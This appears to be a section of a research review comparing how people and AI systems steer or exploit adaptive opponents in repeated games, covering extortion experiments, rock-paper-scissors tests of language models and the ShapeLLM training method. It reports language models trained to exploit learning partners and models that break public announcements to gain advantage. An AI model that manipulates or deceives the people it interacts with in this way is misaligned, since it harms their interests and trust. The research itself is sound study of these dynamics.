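*Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game* (Isa, Wu and colleagues, 2024) followed up the experiment on speed. In the main version, the person and the machine each controlled two numbers instead of one. The Nash equilibrium was at −0.25 on each of the person's two axes, the Stackelberg outcome at 0.25, and the machine's optimum at the centre. Thirty people each saw a circle that showed only their current cost, and tried to keep it as small as possible.

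People again did best against fast machines. They stayed close to the Nash equilibrium when the machine closed 0.1% of the gap to its best reply at each step, stopped around the centre at 1%, and came close to the Stackelberg outcome at 10%. If the machine updated 60 times a second, the rate at which the experimenters recorded data, the 1% machine closed nearly half the gap every second. Even that short delay kept people from leading it to the Stackelberg outcome, much as slow reactions protected the fictitious-play program in the duopoly.

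The machine's cost was close to its minimum at the 1% rate, so a designer could have brought people close to the machine's optimum just by choosing the right rate. But this depends on the game's design, because the optimum happened to lie halfway between the two equilibria.

Another 30 people saw a grid of shaded dots around the cursor, showing the cost of each nearby position if the machine stayed where it was. Their play shifted towards the Nash equilibrium, so the extra information seems to have made them worse at steering. Isa and colleagues suggest that people followed the dots when they couldn't anticipate the machine's reactions. Following the dots amounts to playing the myopic best response.

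But the two groups also differed in other ways. The experimenters told the second group to keep a colour light instead of keeping a circle small, and they recorded only 24 samples a second for this group. If the machine updated at that rate too, it was 2.5 times slower in real time, which by itself would push people towards the Nash equilibrium.

This experiment comes closer than the others to testing people in the steering role, because a person who reaches the Stackelberg outcome has led the machine. It doesn't compare people with a program in that role.

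### Why people resist extortion

*Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014) tested how people respond when a program with a fixed rule extorts them. Sixty students each played 60 rounds against one of four programs, without knowing how long the game would last or what kind of opponent they had.

Two of the programs were extortionate, and the stronger of them enforced the same three-to-one terms as the extorter described earlier. The other two were generous, which means they also rewarded cooperation but aimed never to earn more than the partner.

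| Program | People | Program's average earnings per round |
|---|---|---|
| Strong extortion | 16 | €0.192 |
| Mild extortion | 14 | €0.208 |
| Mild generosity | 14 | €0.235 |
| Strong generosity | 16 | €0.237 |

The extortionate programs earned more than their human partners, as the theory predicts, but less than the generous programs. People cooperated in 34.2% of rounds with the extorters and 67.7% with the generous programs. Cooperation with the generous programs rose from 53.0% in the first ten rounds to 76.0% in the last ten, while the increase with the extorters, from 30.3% to 39.7%, was not significant. By the end, a third of the people facing an extorter never cooperated, compared with one in 30 of those facing a generous program.

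For every ten percentage points by which people cut their cooperation with the strong extorter, they lost about 1.1 cents a round and the program lost 2.9 cents. Hilbe and colleagues therefore describe this refusal to cooperate as a form of costly punishment.

Hilbe and colleagues think a wish for fair outcomes was an important reason people cooperated less with the extortionate programs. More than half the participants said in a questionnaire that equality had affected their decisions. People also learned to cooperate with the generous programs, which were just as complicated and offered similar incentives, so it seems less likely that they lacked the time to learn that cooperating would earn them more.

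Plain reciprocity could also explain much of the difference. People cooperated 81.1% of the time after the program had cooperated and 22.0% of the time after it had defected. The strong extorter opened with a defection and never cooperated after a round in which both had defected. If a person played tit-for-tat against it, both would eventually defect in the same round, and neither would cooperate again. The strong generous program opened with cooperation and still cooperated 36% of the time after mutual defection, so the same person would cooperate with it throughout. This person would seem to be punishing unfairness without having noticed that the terms were unfair.

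*Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* reanalyses the data from the two stronger programs. People cooperated about 31% of the time with both programs in the first three rounds. In the last three rounds, they cooperated 85.4% of the time with the generous program and 33.3% with the extorter. In simulations, a learner whose only objective was its own payoff came to cooperate with both programs, while a learner whose objectives were fairness and efficiency resisted the extorter, as people did. Payoff-seeking alone therefore can't fully explain the results, at least for learners with enough time, but they could reflect either a concern for fairness or simple reciprocity.

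### Longer games and disclosed opponents

Extortion does better when people know that they face a program and have time to learn. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, had 256 students play the strong extorter or the strong generous program. Games lasted at least 60 or at least 500 rounds, and only half the students knew that their opponent was a computer program. These were the results for the programs' earnings:

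| | Told it was a program | Not told |
|---|---|---|
| 60 rounds | No significant difference | Generosity earned more |
| 500 rounds | Extortion earned more | Generosity earned more |

In the long games with a disclosed program, the extorter averaged 2.94 points a round and the generous program 2.26. Mutual cooperation would have given each side 3 points, and half the extorters scored more than that. People's cooperation with the extorter rose from 56% in the first 100 rounds to 76% in the last 100. If people had cooperated with it fully, the extorter would have averaged 3.73, so it got about 70% of the possible gain over mutual defection.

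This lowered the people's own scores. Under the terms the programs enforced, those facing the extorter should have averaged about 1.65 points, compared with 2.75 for those facing the generous program.

Neither time nor disclosure was enough on its own. Among students who didn't know that they faced a program, cooperation with the extorter fell over the 500 rounds. Wang and colleagues found that disclosure removed the difference in cooperation only in the long games. In the 60-round games, students who knew still cooperated more with the generous program. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* cites this experiment for the broader claim that the difference disappears once people know that they face a computer.

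Wang and colleagues suggest that people are less likely to demand fairness from a machine. Another possibility is that the resistance was itself an attempt to teach. A human extorter who lost money this way might learn to offer better terms. A program with a fixed rule can't learn this, so resistance only costs money. Telling people that their opponent is a fixed program takes away both reasons for resisting, and the experiment can't show which one mattered more. (The other students knew that their opponent was "fixed", but they may have taken this to mean the same opponent throughout.)

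The opponent's apparent intentions may also matter. In *The interplay of emotion expressions and strategy in promoting cooperation*, De Melo and Terada found that people cooperated more with a tit-for-tat player when its emotional expressions signalled a cooperative intention than when they signalled a competitive one.

The steerer in both extortion experiments was always a program following a rule that mathematicians had already worked out. D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, found that people who try extortion themselves succeed only in games where it is part of a Nash equilibrium. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, human extorters earned less than generous players unless they received a bonus. The programs had a record similar to that of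 human extorters when they played people who didn't know what they faced. These results don't show that a program extorts better than a person who knows the rule and sticks to it for 500 rounds.

### Influencing a partner in the kitchen

Steering can also help a partner do better. *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) studies *Overcooked*, a video game in which two players share a kitchen and serve soup. It proposes that a program could learn to influence a human partner only from recordings of people playing with each other.

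The recordings may contain no example of one player successfully influencing another, so the proposed method combines pieces of different games. For example, a player in one game might put a plate on a counter, and a player in another might pick up a nearby plate and serve the soup. A program that links the two can infer that moving a plate close to its partner may get the soup served, even if no pair in the recordings ever did this.

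Getting a partner to pick up a plate changes a single action. The paper's method is also meant to change the partner's underlying strategy, which would affect her play for longer and is closer to opponent shaping.

Dezfouli and colleagues mention direct learning from recordings as an alternative to their own approach. They prefer to build a simulated person first because it makes the adversary's methods easier to interpret. With either approach, a program that steers people well will put them in situations that the recordings don't cover, where its predictions are least reliable.

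The recordings also don't show how well people would steer in the same kitchen if they tried. Players busy making soup may never try to change how their partner plays, so a program that influences people more than they influenced each other isn't necessarily better at steering.

### Learning from a machine's example

Machines can also change how people play by demonstrating a task to them. In *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (2025), several generations of people learned a task, with later participants learning from earlier players. Some populations included machine players for the first generation of learners to learn from, while others were entirely human.

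People in the mixed populations made more of the moves the machine would have made. The difference was still there in the fourth generation (p < 0.001), so a machine's example can influence people who learn the task several generations later.

People also acted as teachers in this experiment, since players in the human-only populations learned from earlier players. The machines' advantage was a better strategy to demonstrate, and they did not choose their moves to influence the people learning from them. One participant discovered the best strategy independently, and later players also played more like the machine, so a good human example can spread in the same way.

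## Do AI systems shape opponents better than people do?

Researchers designed each program in the previous section to steer people in one task. Whether AI systems in general shape opponents better than people do is a wider question, and the answer may differ between three abilities. The first is detecting a pattern in an opponent's play. The second is leading an adaptive opponent by giving it a pattern to learn and then breaking it. The third is changing a learner over many games, giving up payoff in the early ones to earn more later.

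Most of the recent evidence concerns language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which can play any game described to them in words. Researchers have compared how well these models and people detect patterns. There is less evidence on leading an adaptive opponent, and nobody seems to have compared how well people and AI systems change a learner over many games.

### Finding a pattern

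Wang and colleagues had four language models play rock-paper-scissors against the 15 programs (seven fixed, eight adaptive) that Brockbank and Vul's students had faced. The models were Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and OpenAI's GPT 5.1 and GPT OSS 120B, a smaller model that anyone can download. Each model played 20 games of 300 rounds against each program.

The two Gemini models and GPT 5.1 won more often than the students against the fixed programs. Their advantage was largest against the two programs that reacted to a win, tie or loss. The students had only begun to beat those two by the end. Neither the students nor any model did much better than chance against the most complex fixed program.

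The three stronger models also found the patterns much sooner than the students did. Wang and colleagues report that the students eventually reached similar win rates, though presumably only against the simpler programs, where they had time to catch up. GPT OSS 120B did worse than the students, and its win rate fell as the games went on. Wang and colleagues suspect it couldn't make use of a long history of moves.

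The models had a large advantage because they received a full list of earlier moves and results before every move, with an instruction to consider the opponent's strategy. The students saw only the latest round and a tally of their progress through the game. A student who wrote everything down and studied it before each move might also have found the harder patterns. The comparison is a fair test of how such systems would do in practice, where they usually have a record to read, but it is weaker evidence about who reasons better.

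Results like these go out of date quickly. Wang and colleagues point to a 2024 study by Fan and others, in which GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 played no better than chance in ten-round games and GPT-4 was still worse than people. Wang and colleagues collected their data in November and December 2025, and Google and OpenAI have both released newer models since. Everyone on Wang's team worked for Google during the study, so they had an interest in how Gemini performed, but OpenAI's GPT 5.1 also beat the students.

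### A habit that wins and loses

An earlier comparison, *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng, Zhou and Wang, 2025), found models more rigid than people. It tested GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.5, Claude 3.7, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 against two programs that each followed a fixed rule 80% of the time after a win or a loss. One program repeated its move after winning and shifted up after losing. The other shifted down after winning and repeated its move after losing. Each model played three 50-round games against each program. The human results came from an earlier experiment, and the analysis of people's habits covered 90 players.

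| Program's rule | People's average lead in wins | Models' average lead | Range across the six models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win: repeat. Lose: shift up | +2.0 | +4.5 | −3.7 to +12.3 |
| Win: shift down. Lose: repeat | +6.4 | −6.4 | −20.3 to +0.7 |

Many of the models tended to shift down after a loss, which can explain much of both results. Suppose a model has just lost with rock against paper, and so shifts down to scissors. If the opponent is the first program, it repeats paper and the model wins. If it is the second program, it shifts down to rock and the model loses again. Such a model can look skilled against the first program while losing many rounds in a row to the second.

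People adjusted to the second program by repeating their winning moves over 20 percentage points more often, which was the right response because that program repeats its losing moves. The models kept shifting down after losses. Models that reason at length before answering did no better, and one of them, DeepSeek-R1, had the worst result.

The averages are rough because they come from only 18 model games per program. The models were also older than those in Wang and colleagues' study, which may explain why the two studies disagree. Both programs followed fixed rules, so this experiment is about detecting patterns and adjusting to them. A shaper needs to do this, but it doesn't change the opponent.

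### Leading an opponent that adapts

In an appendix, Wang and colleagues report the games against the eight adaptive programs. The two Gemini models and GPT 5.1 again did better than the students, this time against every program, and they improved faster. These programs learn from their opponent's moves, so these results are the closest to a direct comparison of people and AI systems facing the same learners.

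But win rates were mostly lower against the adaptive programs than against the fixed ones. Against the two hardest adaptive programs, the students and GPT OSS 120B won less than a third of the rounds, and the three stronger models won slightly more than a third. A player choosing at random would win a third. The stronger models therefore kept these programs from exploiting them, but gained almost nothing from steering them. A player who knew how the programs made their predictions could have won far more.

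The win rates also can't show how the models beat the easier programs. As with the students, a model might win by sticking with each habit until it stops working.

The experiment may also have made leading harder for the models. Each round was a new request that included the moves and results so far, but not the model's earlier reasoning. A model that planned a three-round trap would have had to work out the plan again from its own moves before taking the next step, whereas a person could remember it.

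Wang and colleagues also ran their automated search, which uses Google's AlphaEvolve system, on the models' moves. The simplest programs that predicted each player well suggest that the stronger models keep a more detailed picture of the opponent than people do:

| Player | What the program tracks about the opponent | Numbers tracked |
|---|---|---|
| People, GPT OSS 120B | How often it has played each move | 3 |
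| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash | How often it has played each move after each of its own last moves | 9 |
| GPT 5.1 | How often it has played each move after each pair of its own last two moves | 27 |

Neither the program for people nor any of the models' programs represents the opponent as learning about the player. Wang and colleagues therefore class all four models, like people, as level-1 players, and they connect this to the limited success that both people and models had against the adaptive programs. On this account, the models represent more of the opponent's tendencies than people do, but they don't factor in how their own moves change those tendencies.

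Wang and colleagues also fitted an extended version of Camerer and colleagues' learning model, in which a player can anticipate that the opponent responds to her habits. It predicted every group's moves less well than AlphaEvolve's programs did. This is only weak evidence against foresight, because the extended model differs from those programs in many other ways and leaves out the farsighted teachers in Camerer and colleagues' original model.

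### Training one language model to shape another

Language models can learn to change an opponent over many games if someone trains them to do it. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* introduces a training method called ShapeLLM. Both players start as copies of a small Google model with about two billion parameters, and training proceeds as follows:

1. The two copies play a 20-round game, such as the prisoner's dilemma. In each round, each copy reads the rules and the last pair of moves and answers with a single letter, C or D.
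2. After each game, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts one copy, the learner, to earn more in a single game.
3. The pair plays five games in a row, which make up one trial. The other copy, the shaper, stays unchanged during the trial, but it also sees how often each pair of moves has come up since the trial began.
4. After the trial, the algorithm adjusts the shaper to earn more in total over all 100 rounds.

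The last step makes it a shaper. If cooperating in the first game leads the learner to cooperate in later ones, the later earnings count towards the shaper's total, and training strengthens the early cooperation. The learner is trained on one game at a time, so its training doesn't account for these later effects. Unlike LOLA, the shaper needs no formula for the learner's next update, because the counts show how the learner's play is changing.

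The researchers tried the method on five games. In their prisoner's dilemma, players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, he gets 4 and the other gets 0. In matching pennies, the shaper wins 1 from the learner if their coins match and loses 1 otherwise. In Chicken, two drivers get 2 each if both swerve and lose 5 each if they crash. If only one swerves, he gets 1 and the other gets 3. In the stag hunt, two players who both hunt the stag get 4 each, while hunting hare is safer but yields less. The fifth game is a prisoner's dilemma in which the shaper gets 6 instead of 3 for mutual cooperation.

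After training, each pair played 100 more games. These are the average payoffs per round, and the last column gives the most that the learner could have guaranteed itself whatever the shaper did:

| Game | Each of two ordinary learners | Shaper | Learner facing it | Learner's guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 | 1 |
| Matching pennies | about 0 | 0.99 | −0.99 | 0 |
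| Chicken | 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.01 | 1 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 | 3.96 | 3.96 | 1 |
| Modified prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 | 5.88 | 2.86 | 1 |

In the stag hunt, only one in ten pairs of ordinary learners ended up hunting the stag, but every pair with a shaper did. Both players also did well in the modified prisoner's dilemma. So the same method can lead a learner to a better outcome or exploit it, depending on the shaper's payoffs.

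In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, the shaper began by cooperating often. During training, it first cut its cooperation sharply, then held it at a level that kept the learner cooperating, and finally reduced it slowly until the shaper was defecting against a cooperating learner in nearly every round. When the learner started out less cooperative, the shaper kept cooperating for longer. Cooperating costs the shaper money in every round, so its cooperation looks like a sacrifice for a later gain.

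### How much ShapeLLM shows

A player who always defects in this prisoner's dilemma earns at least 1 a round, but the learner earned only 0.10. In matching pennies, it could have broken even by tossing a coin, but it lost almost every round. The shaper therefore succeeded against a learner that did not use even these simple strategies. The students who faced an extortionate program in the previous section mostly refused to cooperate with it, so the shaper probably would not score as well against people.

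To test whether the shaper's extra information was enough to explain its success, the researchers gave one of two ordinary learners a count of the moves so far in each game. This made no difference in the prisoner's dilemma or matching pennies. In Chicken, the better-informed learner at first seemed to benefit, earning 2.60 to its opponent's 1.38. But when the researchers used different letters for the opponent's moves, which changed the opponent's early play, the better-informed learner always ended up with the worse outcome.

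The experiments did not test whether the shaper benefited from learning slowly. In the main Chicken experiment, the shaper's learning rate was a tenth of the learner's. A quick learner does best by swerving when the other driver goes straight more than one time in seven. A slow player who happens to start above that rate could therefore get the better outcome without foresight, much as people ended up leading the fast machine in the cursor game. Slow learning can't explain the prisoner's dilemma results, because a player who was slow to stop cooperating would get a lower payoff.

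The experiment also involved no people and used one small model. The researchers trained a new shaper for each kind of opponent, often with different training settings, and then tested each shaper with the learner it had trained alongside. The results don't show that a trained shaper could shape a learner it hadn't trained with, or that a language model without this training would try to shape anyone.

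### Are people better at sustaining cooperation?

A shaper often gains most by getting a partner to cooperate and keep cooperating. *Algorithmic Cooperation* (Kasberger, Martin and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of people with pairs of Q-learning programs in 12 versions of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, which differed in the reward for mutual cooperation and in how much the future counted. In all 12 versions, people cooperated more than the programs did at their standard settings, and the difference was significant in eight.

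The result depends on how the researchers set up the programs. When they made the programs try more moves, the programs cooperated more than people did in the versions where both the reward and the weight of the future were very high.

Some of the programs also learned a strategy that cooperates only after both players have defected. Two players who follow it alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, so they cooperate half the time. The strategy disappeared when the researchers kept changing the programs' partners within larger groups.

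Each of these programs learns which actions earn rewards without considering how its partner learns, so none of them is a shaper. Their results show how two ordinary learners fare when neither tries to influence the other. People did better, but the experiment doesn't compare them with a program trained to bring about cooperation.

Zheng and colleagues also compared people and language models in the prisoner's dilemma. When the chance of another round rose from 50% to 75%, people's cooperation rose from 27% to 38%, while the models' average stayed at 38%. The models differed widely, from DeepSeek-R1, which almost never cooperated in these games, to Claude 3.5, which almost always did. None became clearly more cooperative when another round was more likely. A player who cooperates or defects regardless of what happens can do little to teach a partner, because the partner's choices don't affect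 how the player treats them.

Another study is too weak to support either side. Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, tested ten people. They conclude that people cooperated more than the best model after an opponent changed its strategy, but their table shows people cooperating in 62% of rounds and the model in 67%. They also contradict themselves about who adapted faster. If the payoffs in the table are averages per round, they are impossibly high. Someone who cooperates 78.5% of the time in this game can earn at most 3.43 per round, but the table gives 4.12.

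*Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026) reviews 15 studies that compare language models with people and finds that the models tend to be fairer, more cooperative or closer to the Nash equilibrium. Teo relied largely on the studies' abstracts, so this finding is a rough guide. The studies mostly record players' own choices, which provide little evidence of how well those players change a partner who learns. In one of them, by Akata and others, models did well in games that reward self-interest but poorly in games that require coordination.

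### When newer models play each other

More recent models have played repeated games against each other, though not against people. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick play ten rounds in groups of five. In every round, each model wrote a private plan, announced a move to the group and then made its actual choice. In groups that mixed different models, some earned persistently more than others.

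The gaps don't look like shaping, because they were already there in the first round. A shaper's lead should start small, or even negative, and grow as the others learn. Shi and colleagues attribute the gaps to a misunderstanding in which some models treated announcements as binding and others did not.

The models did change their behaviour with experience in some games. In one, five diners split a bill and each chooses a cheap or an expensive meal. When all five were Claude Opus 4.6, every diner broke its announcement in the first round, but only 6% did in the second. In another game, one player has to make a sacrifice for the whole group. GPT-5.2 broke its announcements more often after the early rounds of this game, and Shi and colleagues suggest that it had learned to let others make the sacrifice. Another player might therefore be able to shape how these models behave, but the experiment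 doesn't show any of the models shaping an opponent.

Shi and colleagues also mention a finding by Akata and others that GPT-4 kept defecting permanently after its partner defected once. Like grim trigger, this gives the partner no reason to return to cooperation.

### Shaping through conversation

A language model could also influence opponents by talking to them, but the players in the ShapeLLM experiments could send only single letters. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* suggests that models with more freedom might signal their intentions or negotiate before a move, and leaves open whether this would strengthen or weaken shaping.

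Arguing better than people would not show that a model shapes opponents better, because a persuader can succeed in a single meeting without giving anything up for a later gain. To provide evidence of shaping, a persuasion experiment would need repeated encounters in which the persuader sometimes accepts a worse result and gets a better one later because of it.

### The case for an AI advantage

People make shaping mistakes that a machine can avoid. Many players in the offers game started accepting too soon, and the dog trainers went on praising a dog that was walking in circles to earn more praise. Such mistakes lower total earnings over many games, so training a program to maximise that total discourages them. A program can also practise far more than any person. The adversary that steered people's choices between two squares did this in simulation.

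Memory also helps. Players in the duopoly led slightly more when they could see the whole history, and a language model can consult that history before every move. The models that beat the students at rock-paper-scissors had no special training for the game, and ShapeLLM suggests that even a small model can learn to shape with training. If these abilities can be combined, a current model trained to shape could well do it better than most people. Models overtook people quickly at detecting patterns, which makes this more plausible.

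### Why the advantage is unproven

There seems to be no published experiment in which people and AI systems tried to shape the same learner over many games with the same information. People and AI systems did face the same learners in the games against adaptive programs, but only the AI systems had the full record, and nobody has shown that they led the programs on purpose. ShapeLLM has no human comparison. A person who watched the same learner for hundreds of games might also notice that it keeps cooperating while she defects.

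An advantage against programs may also not carry over to people. The learner in the ShapeLLM experiments settled for less than it could have guaranteed itself, whereas people often refuse a bad deal even when refusing lowers their own payoff. People may also play differently when they know they face a machine. Teo lists an experiment by Barak and Costa-Gomes in which people chose significantly lower numbers in a beauty contest against language models than against other people. A shaper trained on records of people playing each other would then have the wrong model of its opponent.

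The case for AI is stronger if records and practice count as part of a shaper's ability. They do count for someone who has to bargain repeatedly with an AI system, because the system will have them and she probably won't. But an advantage that comes from records and practice doesn't show that people are poor at steering others. One internet player found a nearly optimal way to manipulate the best-responding firm after only reading the rules and playing a few games. No one has tested how many others could do the same with a full record, a calculator and as much practice as a program gets.
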